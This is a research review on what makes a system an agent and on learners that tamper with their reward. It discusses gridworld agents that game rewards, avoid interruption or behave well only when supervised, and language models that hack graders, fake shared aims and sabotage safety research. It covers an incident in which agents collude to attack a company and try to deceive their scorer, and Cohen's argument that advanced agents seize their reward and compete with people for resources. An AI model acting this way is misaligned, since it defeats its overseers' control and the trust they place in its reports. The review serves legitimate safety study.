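| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
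| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |

A mouse that follows the last column passes the test, but one that always goes right fails, even though it does equally well in the first row.

Two more experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should not change its choice, which confirms that it was responding to the consequences of its actions. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, changing the ice should not change its choice either, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. By repeating such experiments on every variable, Kenton and colleagues can work out which variables are decisions and which are goals, provided the agents respond optimally to each change and a few other assumptions hold.

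### Who answers the counterfactual?

The definition is counterfactual, because it concerns what the mouse would do if the world were different. The experimenter needs to consider this possibility, but the mouse doesn't.

Suppose the mouse stores only two numbers, its average rewards for going left and right. After each trial, it shifts the number for the side it chose a tenth of the way towards the reward it got. At first the numbers are about 0.30 for left and 0.70 for right, so it goes right, except in one trial in twenty, when it explores the left. Then the cheese moves, as in the second row of the table. The value of right falls quickly and the value of left rises slowly. After about 22 trials on average, left has the higher value and the mouse starts going left.

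This mouse passes the test without representing ice or cheese, or working out what the other choice would have brought. Kenton and colleagues treat a bandit algorithm the same way. They count its policy as adapting because each reward influences its later choices, and they measure the policy only after learning has settled.

The theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent has a causal model if it can choose a good policy as soon as it knows what has changed. A learner that can practise after every change needs much less than a causal model.

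Now suppose the experimenter freezes the two numbers before moving the cheese. The mouse keeps going right and finds the cheese in only 30 per cent of trials, however long the experiment lasts. Before the cheese moved, nobody could have told this mouse from the learning mouse by watching where they usually went. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process of most reinforcement learners is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't.

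Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat similarly. If somebody turns the heater into a cooler, an existing thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. If the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself, but it is one when considered together with the process that created it. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

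Some frozen policies are more flexible than the mouse with two numbers. A policy that receives the cheese's position as an input can turn left when the cheese is on the left. But this policy doesn't adjust when the effects of its actions change. If the ice starts to carry the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, the mouse still turns towards the cheese and reaches it only a quarter of the time.

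A policy with memory can do both. For example, the recurrent network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained kept adjusting to new rewards after they froze its weights. Training had produced a policy that could itself adapt, at least to the kinds of change that occurred in training.

Abel and colleagues criticise the field for treating learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. If a task never changes, designers can freeze an agent that has found the best policy without making it perform worse. But if agency consists in adapting to change, freezing the system may remove what made it an agent.

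### Where the agent begins and ends

Whether the thermostat passes depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. In a similar example from Kenton and colleagues, an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer from the blueprint, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading.

- If a model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal.
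- If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is the decision.
- If it leaves out the reading, the thermometer is the goal.

Nothing about the engineer or the factory differs between these descriptions.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In an *actor-critic* learner, one component (the critic) predicts the reward of each action, and another (the actor) takes the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, Kenton and colleagues find two agents. The critic's goal is to predict reward accurately, and the actor's goal is a high prediction. In a less detailed model, the whole system is a single agent whose goal is reward. Someone who examined only the critic might conclude that it does not aim to influence reward, even though the system as a whole does.

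MacDermott and colleagues object that the test's result also depends on how the modeller labels the variables. The modeller must separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from *mechanism* variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other. They point out that a modeller can draw the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and that the test finds an agent only in the version that has them.

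*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel, André Barreto and colleagues, generalises the point. It argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, which includes where an observer draws the system's boundary, which goals count as meaningful, and what counts as adapting. Some answers are still better than others, because once two observers agree to consider only the thermostat on the wall, and not its designers, they can test whether it adapts.

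### Accounts that ask for more

#### Intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, say that an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since he would still have wanted to start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

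We can apply this to the robot that covers its sensor in the original room, where covering always brings a reward of 1:

- If cleaning also guaranteed a dust-free reading, it would bring a reward of 1 as well. The robot therefore intended the reading.
- If cleaning also guaranteed a cloth over the sensor, it would again bring 1. The robot therefore intended to cover the sensor, as a means to the reading.
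- If cleaning also guaranteed a dirty floor, the uncovered sensor would register dust and the reward would be 0. The dirty floor was therefore a side effect.

The full definition is stricter, because an agent can't intentionally cause something that would have happened whatever it did. In 80% of rounds, cleaning would also have produced a dust-free reading. The robot intentionally causes the reading only in the remaining 20% of rounds, where cleaning would have failed, and identifying those rounds requires a strict counterfactual.

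The causal model in this definition represents what the agent believes, so the definition does not apply to the robot with a table of average rewards, which has no beliefs about cloths or sensors. Since researchers can rarely examine a system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and check whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only when doing so brings strictly more reward.

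They apply the behavioural version to an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right ran to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course to collect the coin, so the test implies that they intended to get it.

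Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already contained the word, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. This behaviour is consistent with an intention to make the user say "banana".

Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. The added sentence may instead have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

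In these demonstrations, Ward and colleagues count any difference in the meaning of GPT-4's replies as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat also has intentions, since it stops heating once a warm room is guaranteed. The thermostat's input has changed but its rule has not, and the same may be true of a language model that reads a different prompt. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, and that it suits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent.

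#### Acting for reasons

Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that reinforcement learners in general can have a minimal form of agency. He reserves a more demanding form for learners that use a model of their environment to search forward through the consequences of their actions, and thinks we may reasonably call this acting for reasons. The distinction resembles Dickinson's criterion for goal-directed action in animals, but forward search requires more than a stored link between an action and its outcome.

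#### Keeping oneself going

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, base their definition on living things. They require an agent to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It must also be a source of its interactions with the environment, which they call *interactional asymmetry*, and it must regulate those interactions by norms that come from its own need to continue existing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions because it needs food to survive, whereas a chess program doesn't because losing a game doesn't threaten its existence.

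*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a working definition that it describes as very weak. The definition requires perception and accepts any goal for any agent, whereas Barandiaran and his colleagues accept only goals that matter to the agent's survival as the kind of system it is.

### Five cases

The table applies the accounts to a thermostat, a Q-learner during training, the same learner's frozen policy, a chess program that searches through future moves, and a language model that can use tools such as a web browser. The theorists discuss only some of these cases. The other entries apply their definitions and assume that each system is reasonably good at its task.

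| Account | Thermostat | Q-learner in training | Frozen policy | Chess program | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett; Orseau and colleagues: does a goal predict it best? | Borderline | Increasingly, as it improves | Yes, if its task is complex | Yes | Often, once it has a task |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how much does a goal help to predict it? | A lot, for temperature | More as it improves | A lot, for its training goal | A lot, for winning | Depends on the outcome measured |
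| Kenton and colleagues: would its policy adapt? | No, but yes with its designers | Yes | Generally no | Yes, if its model includes the change | To changes it can read about or observe |
| Ward and colleagues: does it intend outcomes? | No, since its rule is fixed | Only in the behavioural sense | No | Yes, within the game | Some evidence, open to dispute |
| Butlin: does it act for reasons? | No | No, but minimal agency | No | Yes, if it is also a reinforcement learner | Only if it searches with a model |
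| Barandiaran and colleagues: does it maintain itself? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Abel, Barreto and colleagues: what does the answer depend on? | Whether its designers are included | The period over which it adapts | Whether its training is included | Whether winning counts as its own goal | Whether its tools and instructions are included |

The accounts of Kenton and Butlin distinguish the Q-learner from its frozen policy, even though the two may take the same actions in every situation. The prediction-based accounts do not, because they depend only on how a system behaves under observed conditions.

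The chess program passes most of the tests, but it is an agent only within chess. If a new rule lets pawns move backwards, the program ignores the new moves until the programmers add the rule to its model, and then its play changes immediately. A language model can be told about a change through its prompt or its tools, so it can respond to a wider range of changes without retraining. Whether it responds well enough to pass the test depends on the task.

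### Too permissive or too demanding?

Critics of the permissive accounts can point to systems whose success is accidental or comes entirely from their designers. The robot programmed to cover its sensor behaves as if it wanted reward, so an observer may describe it as a reward-seeking agent and then wrongly expect it to use other ways of getting reward. Kenton and colleagues make a similar complaint about Orseau's method, which is based only on a system's actual behaviour and could therefore classify a perfectly placed rock as an agent. They add that the method can do little to distinguish agents from other systems when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because "it always covers" is already as short as any description of a goal.

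A defender can reply that describing a system by its goal is justified where the description predicts well, and that Dennett's idea promised no more than this. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly treat their score as a measure of evidence about a system's goals, and suggest that researchers could also measure it after changing the environment. This is a good reply, but it removes much of the difference between the accounts, because checking predictions under changed conditions is close to Kenton's test.

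The demanding accounts have the opposite problem, because they exclude systems that may still do everything people were worried about. The robot with a table of averages has no intentions in the subjective sense, doesn't act for reasons and doesn't maintain itself, but its sensor still ends up under a cloth. Some of the conditions are also hard to check, because researchers often can't tell whether a network searches forward or what it believes.

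Supporters of the demanding accounts can answer that they aren't trying to explain performance. Barandiaran and his colleagues want to know what makes a goal the system's own, and a theory of blame has to distinguish what somebody intended from a side effect. Intention and forward search also make a practical difference. A robot that covers its sensor because its model predicts a dust-free reading will try a cardboard box when there is no cloth, even if it has never used a box before, whereas the robot with the table will use a box only after one has covered the sensor by accident.

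Self-maintenance does not by itself give a system the ability to predict the reward of actions it did not take. A chess program that had to win games to stay switched on would come closer to having goals of its own, but that would not make it better at predicting the results of moves it had never tried.

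## Learners that interfere with their own reward, from small grids to language models

A learner can interfere with its reward because it once did so by accident, or because it predicts what would happen if it did. Researchers have studied this and related behaviour in learners ranging from a program with one adjustable number to language models that write software. The simplest learners could only have discovered it by accident. Language models have been trained on text about tests and how people cheat on them, so it is much less clear which explanation applies to them.

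### When interference is an instrumental goal

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent would gain from interfering, whether or not it notices. They say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. To look for such events they use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here is the core of their diagram for an agent that can change its own reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a number:

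```
           ┌──> objects in the world ──┐
action ────┤                           ├──> observed reward
           └──> reward function ───────┘
```

The action can raise the reward by changing the world, as the designers intended (the upper path), or by changing the program that calculates the reward (the lower path). The cleaning robot's cloth instead changes the information the program receives and leaves the program alone, so the path runs from the action through the cloth and the sensor reading to the reward.

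The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence the reward function only if a path in the diagram from its action to its reward passes through that function. Even if there is such a path, we can't tell from the diagram alone whether the agent has this goal. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain from tampering.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward for each rock and each diamond in that area. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds. The agent can change the settings to the intended values by visiting a user, and it can also flip either setting by standing on that setting's tile.

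Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. With the intended settings, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by bringing in only the diamond. An optimal agent that maximises observed reward sets the values of diamonds and rocks to +1 and brings in all three objects, which earns 3 per step.

Some other designs remove the incentive to do this. An agent can score future states with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from later having one that gives higher rewards. If it also foresees that a new reward function would change its behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its current aims will last, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

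Another design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. To work out that function, the agent has to answer a strict counterfactual question.

These results describe optimal agents. Everitt and colleagues leave open how capable a real agent must be to act on an instrumental goal. They think the agent may need advanced causal reasoning, or may be able to do it in another way.

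### An outer loop around a myopic learner

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a learner with a single parameter, which sets how likely it is to defect instead of cooperate. It plays each round against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
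| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 1/2 more reward in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should ignore the next round and defect, and it did so with ordinary policy-gradient training.

They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many copies of the learner in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. None of them had predicted the next round. Some happened to cooperate, which earned them higher rewards, so the outer loop copied them.

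The effect appeared even when the interval was a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the outer loop compares rewards. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximise total reward over the interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

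Even without an outer loop, a myopic Q-learner kept cooperating in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds in three of five runs. If cooperating and defecting were equally common as the previous choice, it would learn a value of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But a learner that mostly repeats its choices mainly receives −1/2 for defecting twice in a row and 0 for cooperating twice in a row, so the two values can stay close enough for cooperation to persist.

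The myopic cleaning robot from the beginning could end up covering its sensor in a similar way. It would not fetch a cloth from the cupboard to get more reward in later rounds. But if designers trained many such robots and kept copying those with the highest recent reward, they would probably copy one that had fetched the cloth by chance.

Krueger and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated news service, where showing people a type of article makes them more interested in it. A recommender with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately and changed users' interests faster and further. The loop increased this change only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The simulation was built so that recommendations change people's interests, so it can't be used to measure how much this happens in real services, but the results suggest that changing the training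 method alone can increase the effect.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the simple game, but it did not work well in the news service.

### Why SARSA learns to avoid interruption

People sometimes have to stop a robot while it is still learning, and the robot can learn to avoid being stopped. This interferes with its overseers' control rather than its reward, so it isn't reward interference in the strict sense, but a learner can acquire both behaviours in the same way.

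Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot gets no reward. If we count each trip as one choice, the average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

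Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. The robot then records the action people forced on it as its own. Whether this solves the problem depends on the learning rule. SARSA updates its value estimates using the action the robot actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best available action.

A small example with a discount factor of 0.5 proves the difference. In the first state, action a brings a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a second state, while action b brings 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a brings 1 again, but overseers sometimes interrupt the agent and force it to take b, which brings nothing there.

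Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If overseers interrupt at least half the time, always taking a is worth at most 1 now, 0.25 from the next step and 0.5 from all later steps. That total of 1.75 is less than 1.8, so SARSA learns to take b and stays out of the state where overseers can interrupt it. Q-learning still values a at 2 because its update ignores the forced action, so it keeps taking a when it is not interrupted.

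The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so overseers can't interrupt it every time from the start. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change gives SARSA the same property. After an interruption, the modified version updates its values with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one people forced on it.

SARSA avoids interruption without representing overseers or predicting what they will do. Repeated interruptions have simply lowered one number in its table.

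### Deep learners in small grids

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether neural networks would learn this kind of behaviour. They built grids no larger than ten cells by ten, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. They trained two model-free programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each grid. A2C adjusts a policy directly, as the policy-gradient robot does, while Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning.

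In the tomato-watering grid, the agent gets a reward at each step for every tomato plant that looks watered. Each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step, so the agent should keep walking round to water them. If it steps onto a cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. Both programs learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. Of the experiments, this one is the most like putting a cloth over a dust sensor.

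In another grid, a boat gets 3 points each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction. Instead of completing laps, both programs moved back and forth over an arrow, which earns just as many points. Everitt and colleagues would not call this tampering, because the boat exploits a badly defined reward without interfering with the reward process.

Both programs also treated supervision as part of the environment. In one grid, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe this. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both programs learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

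Another grid tests the theory of interruption. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it must cross a cell where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck until the episode ends at step 100. Stepping on a button first prevents this but makes the route longer. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the button route takes 14, the direct route earns either 40 or −100 points, an average of −30, and the button route earns 36. A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's results predict. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it.

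An agent can also do worse by ignoring later changes in its own behaviour. In one grid, a flask of whisky gives 5 points but makes the agent move at random most of the time, so the agent takes much longer to reach gold worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the state afterwards as if it could still walk straight to the gold. A version of Rainbow that used SARSA's rule learned to avoid the flask.

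Neither program has a model that could predict what the bucket does. Rainbow started with entirely random moves and gradually made fewer of them. A million steps is at least 10,000 episodes, so it had plenty of chances to enter the bucket cell by accident. Another test suggests how little of the programs' knowledge carried over to new situations. After both had learned to cross a lake of lava, Leike and colleagues moved the bridge by one cell. The programs sometimes ran into the lava, and they averaged scores of −72.5 and −78.5. If somebody moved the bucket to a new cell after training, these programs would probably not look for it.

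### Language models that cheat on tests

In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated *grader* often scores tasks such as programming by running tests. A model can raise its score by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that current agents often do this or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being told not to.

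A language model can learn to interfere with its reward by accident, as Rainbow did with the bucket, because it produces many different attempts in training and reward reinforces the ones that pass. But it was also trained on text about software tests, so it could predict the effect of an exploit it has never tried.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a direct way to tell whether they predicted a reward or found it by accident. MIRI cites a study by Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied "metagaming", or reasoning about the training or testing process around a task, in checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. By the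 end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model had concluded that it was in a test.

Reasoning about the grader can also reach the wrong conclusion. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but then conclude that the grader rewards following them. A model that acted on this conclusion would get a low score even though it was trying to please the grader, so measuring its reward would not reveal the attempt.

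Readers disagree about what the transcripts show. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* rereads some of them and doubts that they contain the reasoning Schoen and Nitishinskaya report. A reply quoted there notes that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low during the same stretch of training, and that metagaming is not harmful in itself. Written reasoning is at best partial evidence, because a model may act on something it doesn't write down, or write down reasons that don't affect what it does.

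### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested what else models learn when they learn to cheat. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained on programming tasks with exploitable graders went on to misbehave in ways the graders had never rewarded. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

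This spread is hard to explain as a narrow habit such as "return the expected answer when there is a test". It might come from a general policy of seeking reward, but sabotaging research brought no reward in training, so a reward-seeking model would need another reason to do it. Another explanation is that cheating makes the model act more like characters who cheat, who also do other bad things in the texts it was trained on.

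Two further findings favour this last explanation. First, according to the work that *Shallow Beliefs* reviews, training on written examples of reward hacking can also cause wider misbehaviour, even though this training teaches a model to imitate text and involves no reward to predict. Second, the most reliable remedy in the 2025 experiment was *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to give an innocent explanation for the unusual behaviour. The model can still cheat and earn the same reward, but the cheating no longer implies a dishonest character, and the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear.

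*Shallow Beliefs* concludes that teaching a model different beliefs through synthetic documents does not have the same protective effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests after such training may therefore still have learned to misbehave in contexts the tests don't cover.

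### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues the developers' aims and one that pursues the grader's approval behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who dislike it, and the second swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task.

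Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap. In one of their examples, a model chose the users' preferred option because it had concluded that graders would reward this choice.

The clearest result comes from a task that the model can complete only by breaking a promise it made to its supervisor to be honest. The table shows how often two checkpoints of o3 broke the promise. Both came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training.

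| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's rate was close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded completing the task.

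Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend across 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. As training continued, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, its choices changed comparatively little. This suggests that training increased the influence of beliefs about the grader specifically, rather than the influence of documents in general.

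They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in versions that other researchers had trained to hack rewards.

These are the strongest results so far for the view that some language models choose by predicted reward. But they don't establish that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense, which requires that a model would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. A model that breaks its promise still completes the task. One published transcript comes closer, in which a user asks for an odd number, the model sees that a grader rewards even ones, and it disregards the request. Højmark and colleagues note that they picked their transcripts as striking examples.

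Their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that want the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The results for o3 also don't directly describe the version that OpenAI released. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from the same training, and one reader suggests that safety training in between could explain the difference.

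### The agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a test of hacking skills, and many of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research then sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

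According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They were trying to find clues in records of other test runs.

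Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon found a way to work out the codes without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained that way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. OpenAI had not implemented one, so the codes would have earned a passing score.

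This is hard to explain as a habit of doing whatever has brought reward in similar tests, because the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They acted on a wrong prediction of what the scorer would do. Their reasoning also suggests that they were thinking about the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts expressed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

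Other behaviour fits less well with agents that each wanted their own reward. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own score but would give the group information about the scorer. Recruiters sought out agents with little left to lose, and told some of them that their score was already beyond saving, which partly explains why they would take the risk. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

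The incident doesn't show whether the agents preferred reward to the task, because those with impossible tasks could not have completed them honestly. The investigators also could not run further tests on the main model involved. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warn that these AI agents were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

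### Habit, imitation or predicted reward

There are three main explanations for why these language models interfere with their own reward. They may repeat exploits that training reinforced, imitate the cheats and reward-seeking machines described in their training texts, or predict what the grader will reward and choose accordingly.

Habit probably explains many routine exploits, such as returning expected answers in a familiar kind of programming test. It does not easily explain why the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed, or why agents held back an answer that would have passed. Imitation explains well why misbehaviour spreads from cheating to sabotage. Imitation alone explains the trend in o3 less well, because both checkpoints had read the same texts before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning might still have made the model more likely to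 imitate some of those texts than others.

A broader habit could explain more of the evidence. If training has reinforced the rule "find out what the grader wants and do that", the model would respond to new documents about its grader and would investigate an unfamiliar scorer. Following this rule is also a way of choosing by predicted reward, so here the two explanations describe the same behaviour. They still differ over how far it extends, since a rule learned on programming tests might not operate in an ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation.

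To test whether a model acts on predicted reward rather than from narrow habit or imitation, researchers could use an action that no grader has rewarded and that texts do not associate with cheating, such as ending every file with the same harmless word. They would teach some copies of the model that the grader gives extra reward for this action, and teach other copies that users like it.

| Explanation | If the grader is said to pay for it | If users are said to like it |
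|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | No change, since the action has no history of reward | No change |
| Imitation | Change if the model's texts depict such obedience | Possibly a similar change |
| Predicted reward | Change, and more of it for a larger bonus | Little change unless the model expects the grader to agree |

The style tests by Højmark and colleagues already come close to this, but it would be useful to vary the size of the bonus too. If the model responds to a large bonus and ignores one too small to make the action worthwhile, it is weighing predicted rewards and not just obeying the grader. To test for a reward optimiser, the documents would need to describe a bonus that the model can get only by leaving the task undone. To test whether it pursues reward for its own sake, they could add that the score will not affect training or deployment.

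Researchers could use a grid to test foresight. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the grids of 2017 with language models in place of A2C and Rainbow. A language model that goes straight to the bucket in its first episode cannot have learned to do so by trial in that grid. But it may have learned what the bucket does from descriptions of the tomato grid, which have been public since 2017. To rule this out, researchers would need a new grid with an unfamiliar object whose effect on the reward the model could work out only from the rules.

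## The argument that advanced agents take control of their reward

Experiments on present systems can't settle what much more capable agents would do, so Cohen and colleagues argue from assumptions. They conclude that an advanced agent that has to learn how its environment works will probably decide that its reward depends on the signal it receives, rather than on what the signal was meant to report, and will then take control of the signal.

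### Two explanations for the same rewards

Cohen and Hutter present the argument through a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The agent has no ready-made model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that number.

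The magic box never measures the wrong thing, so the thought experiment removes designers' usual worry about bad measurements. Another problem remains, because even a perfect measurement has to reach the agent through some physical device, and the agent may be able to act on that device. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying reward more carefully.

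After a while, two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received:

- On the *distal* hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box.
- On the *proximal* hypothesis, reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" here means far from the agent and "proximal" means close to it. The agent can't tell from its record which hypothesis is right if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

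The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No such experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

The interviewers asked whether designers could show the agent a few such cases in training and mark them as false rewards, for example by pressing a button. Cohen answered that the agent could switch to the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This hypothesis also fits the new data and is only slightly more complicated than the old one. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent never considers it.

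Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Cohen imagines an agent that can use spare resources to raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the alternative is no reward, the improvement is worth 0.9 years of reward on average. An agent that loses nothing by using energy would make this improvement and then look for the next one, such as a defence against comets. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and leave them none to live on.

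One of the interviewers suggested that the agent could more easily change the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the computer off, so the agent would still have to secure the computer.

### When the experiment pays

The cleaning robot shows how an agent might decide whether to run the test. The robot has only ever cleaned, and it considers two hypotheses about its reward: the distal hypothesis that it is rewarded for a clean floor, and the proximal hypothesis that it is rewarded for a dust-free sensor reading.

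| Action | Average reward if the distal hypothesis is right | Average reward if the proximal hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 1 |

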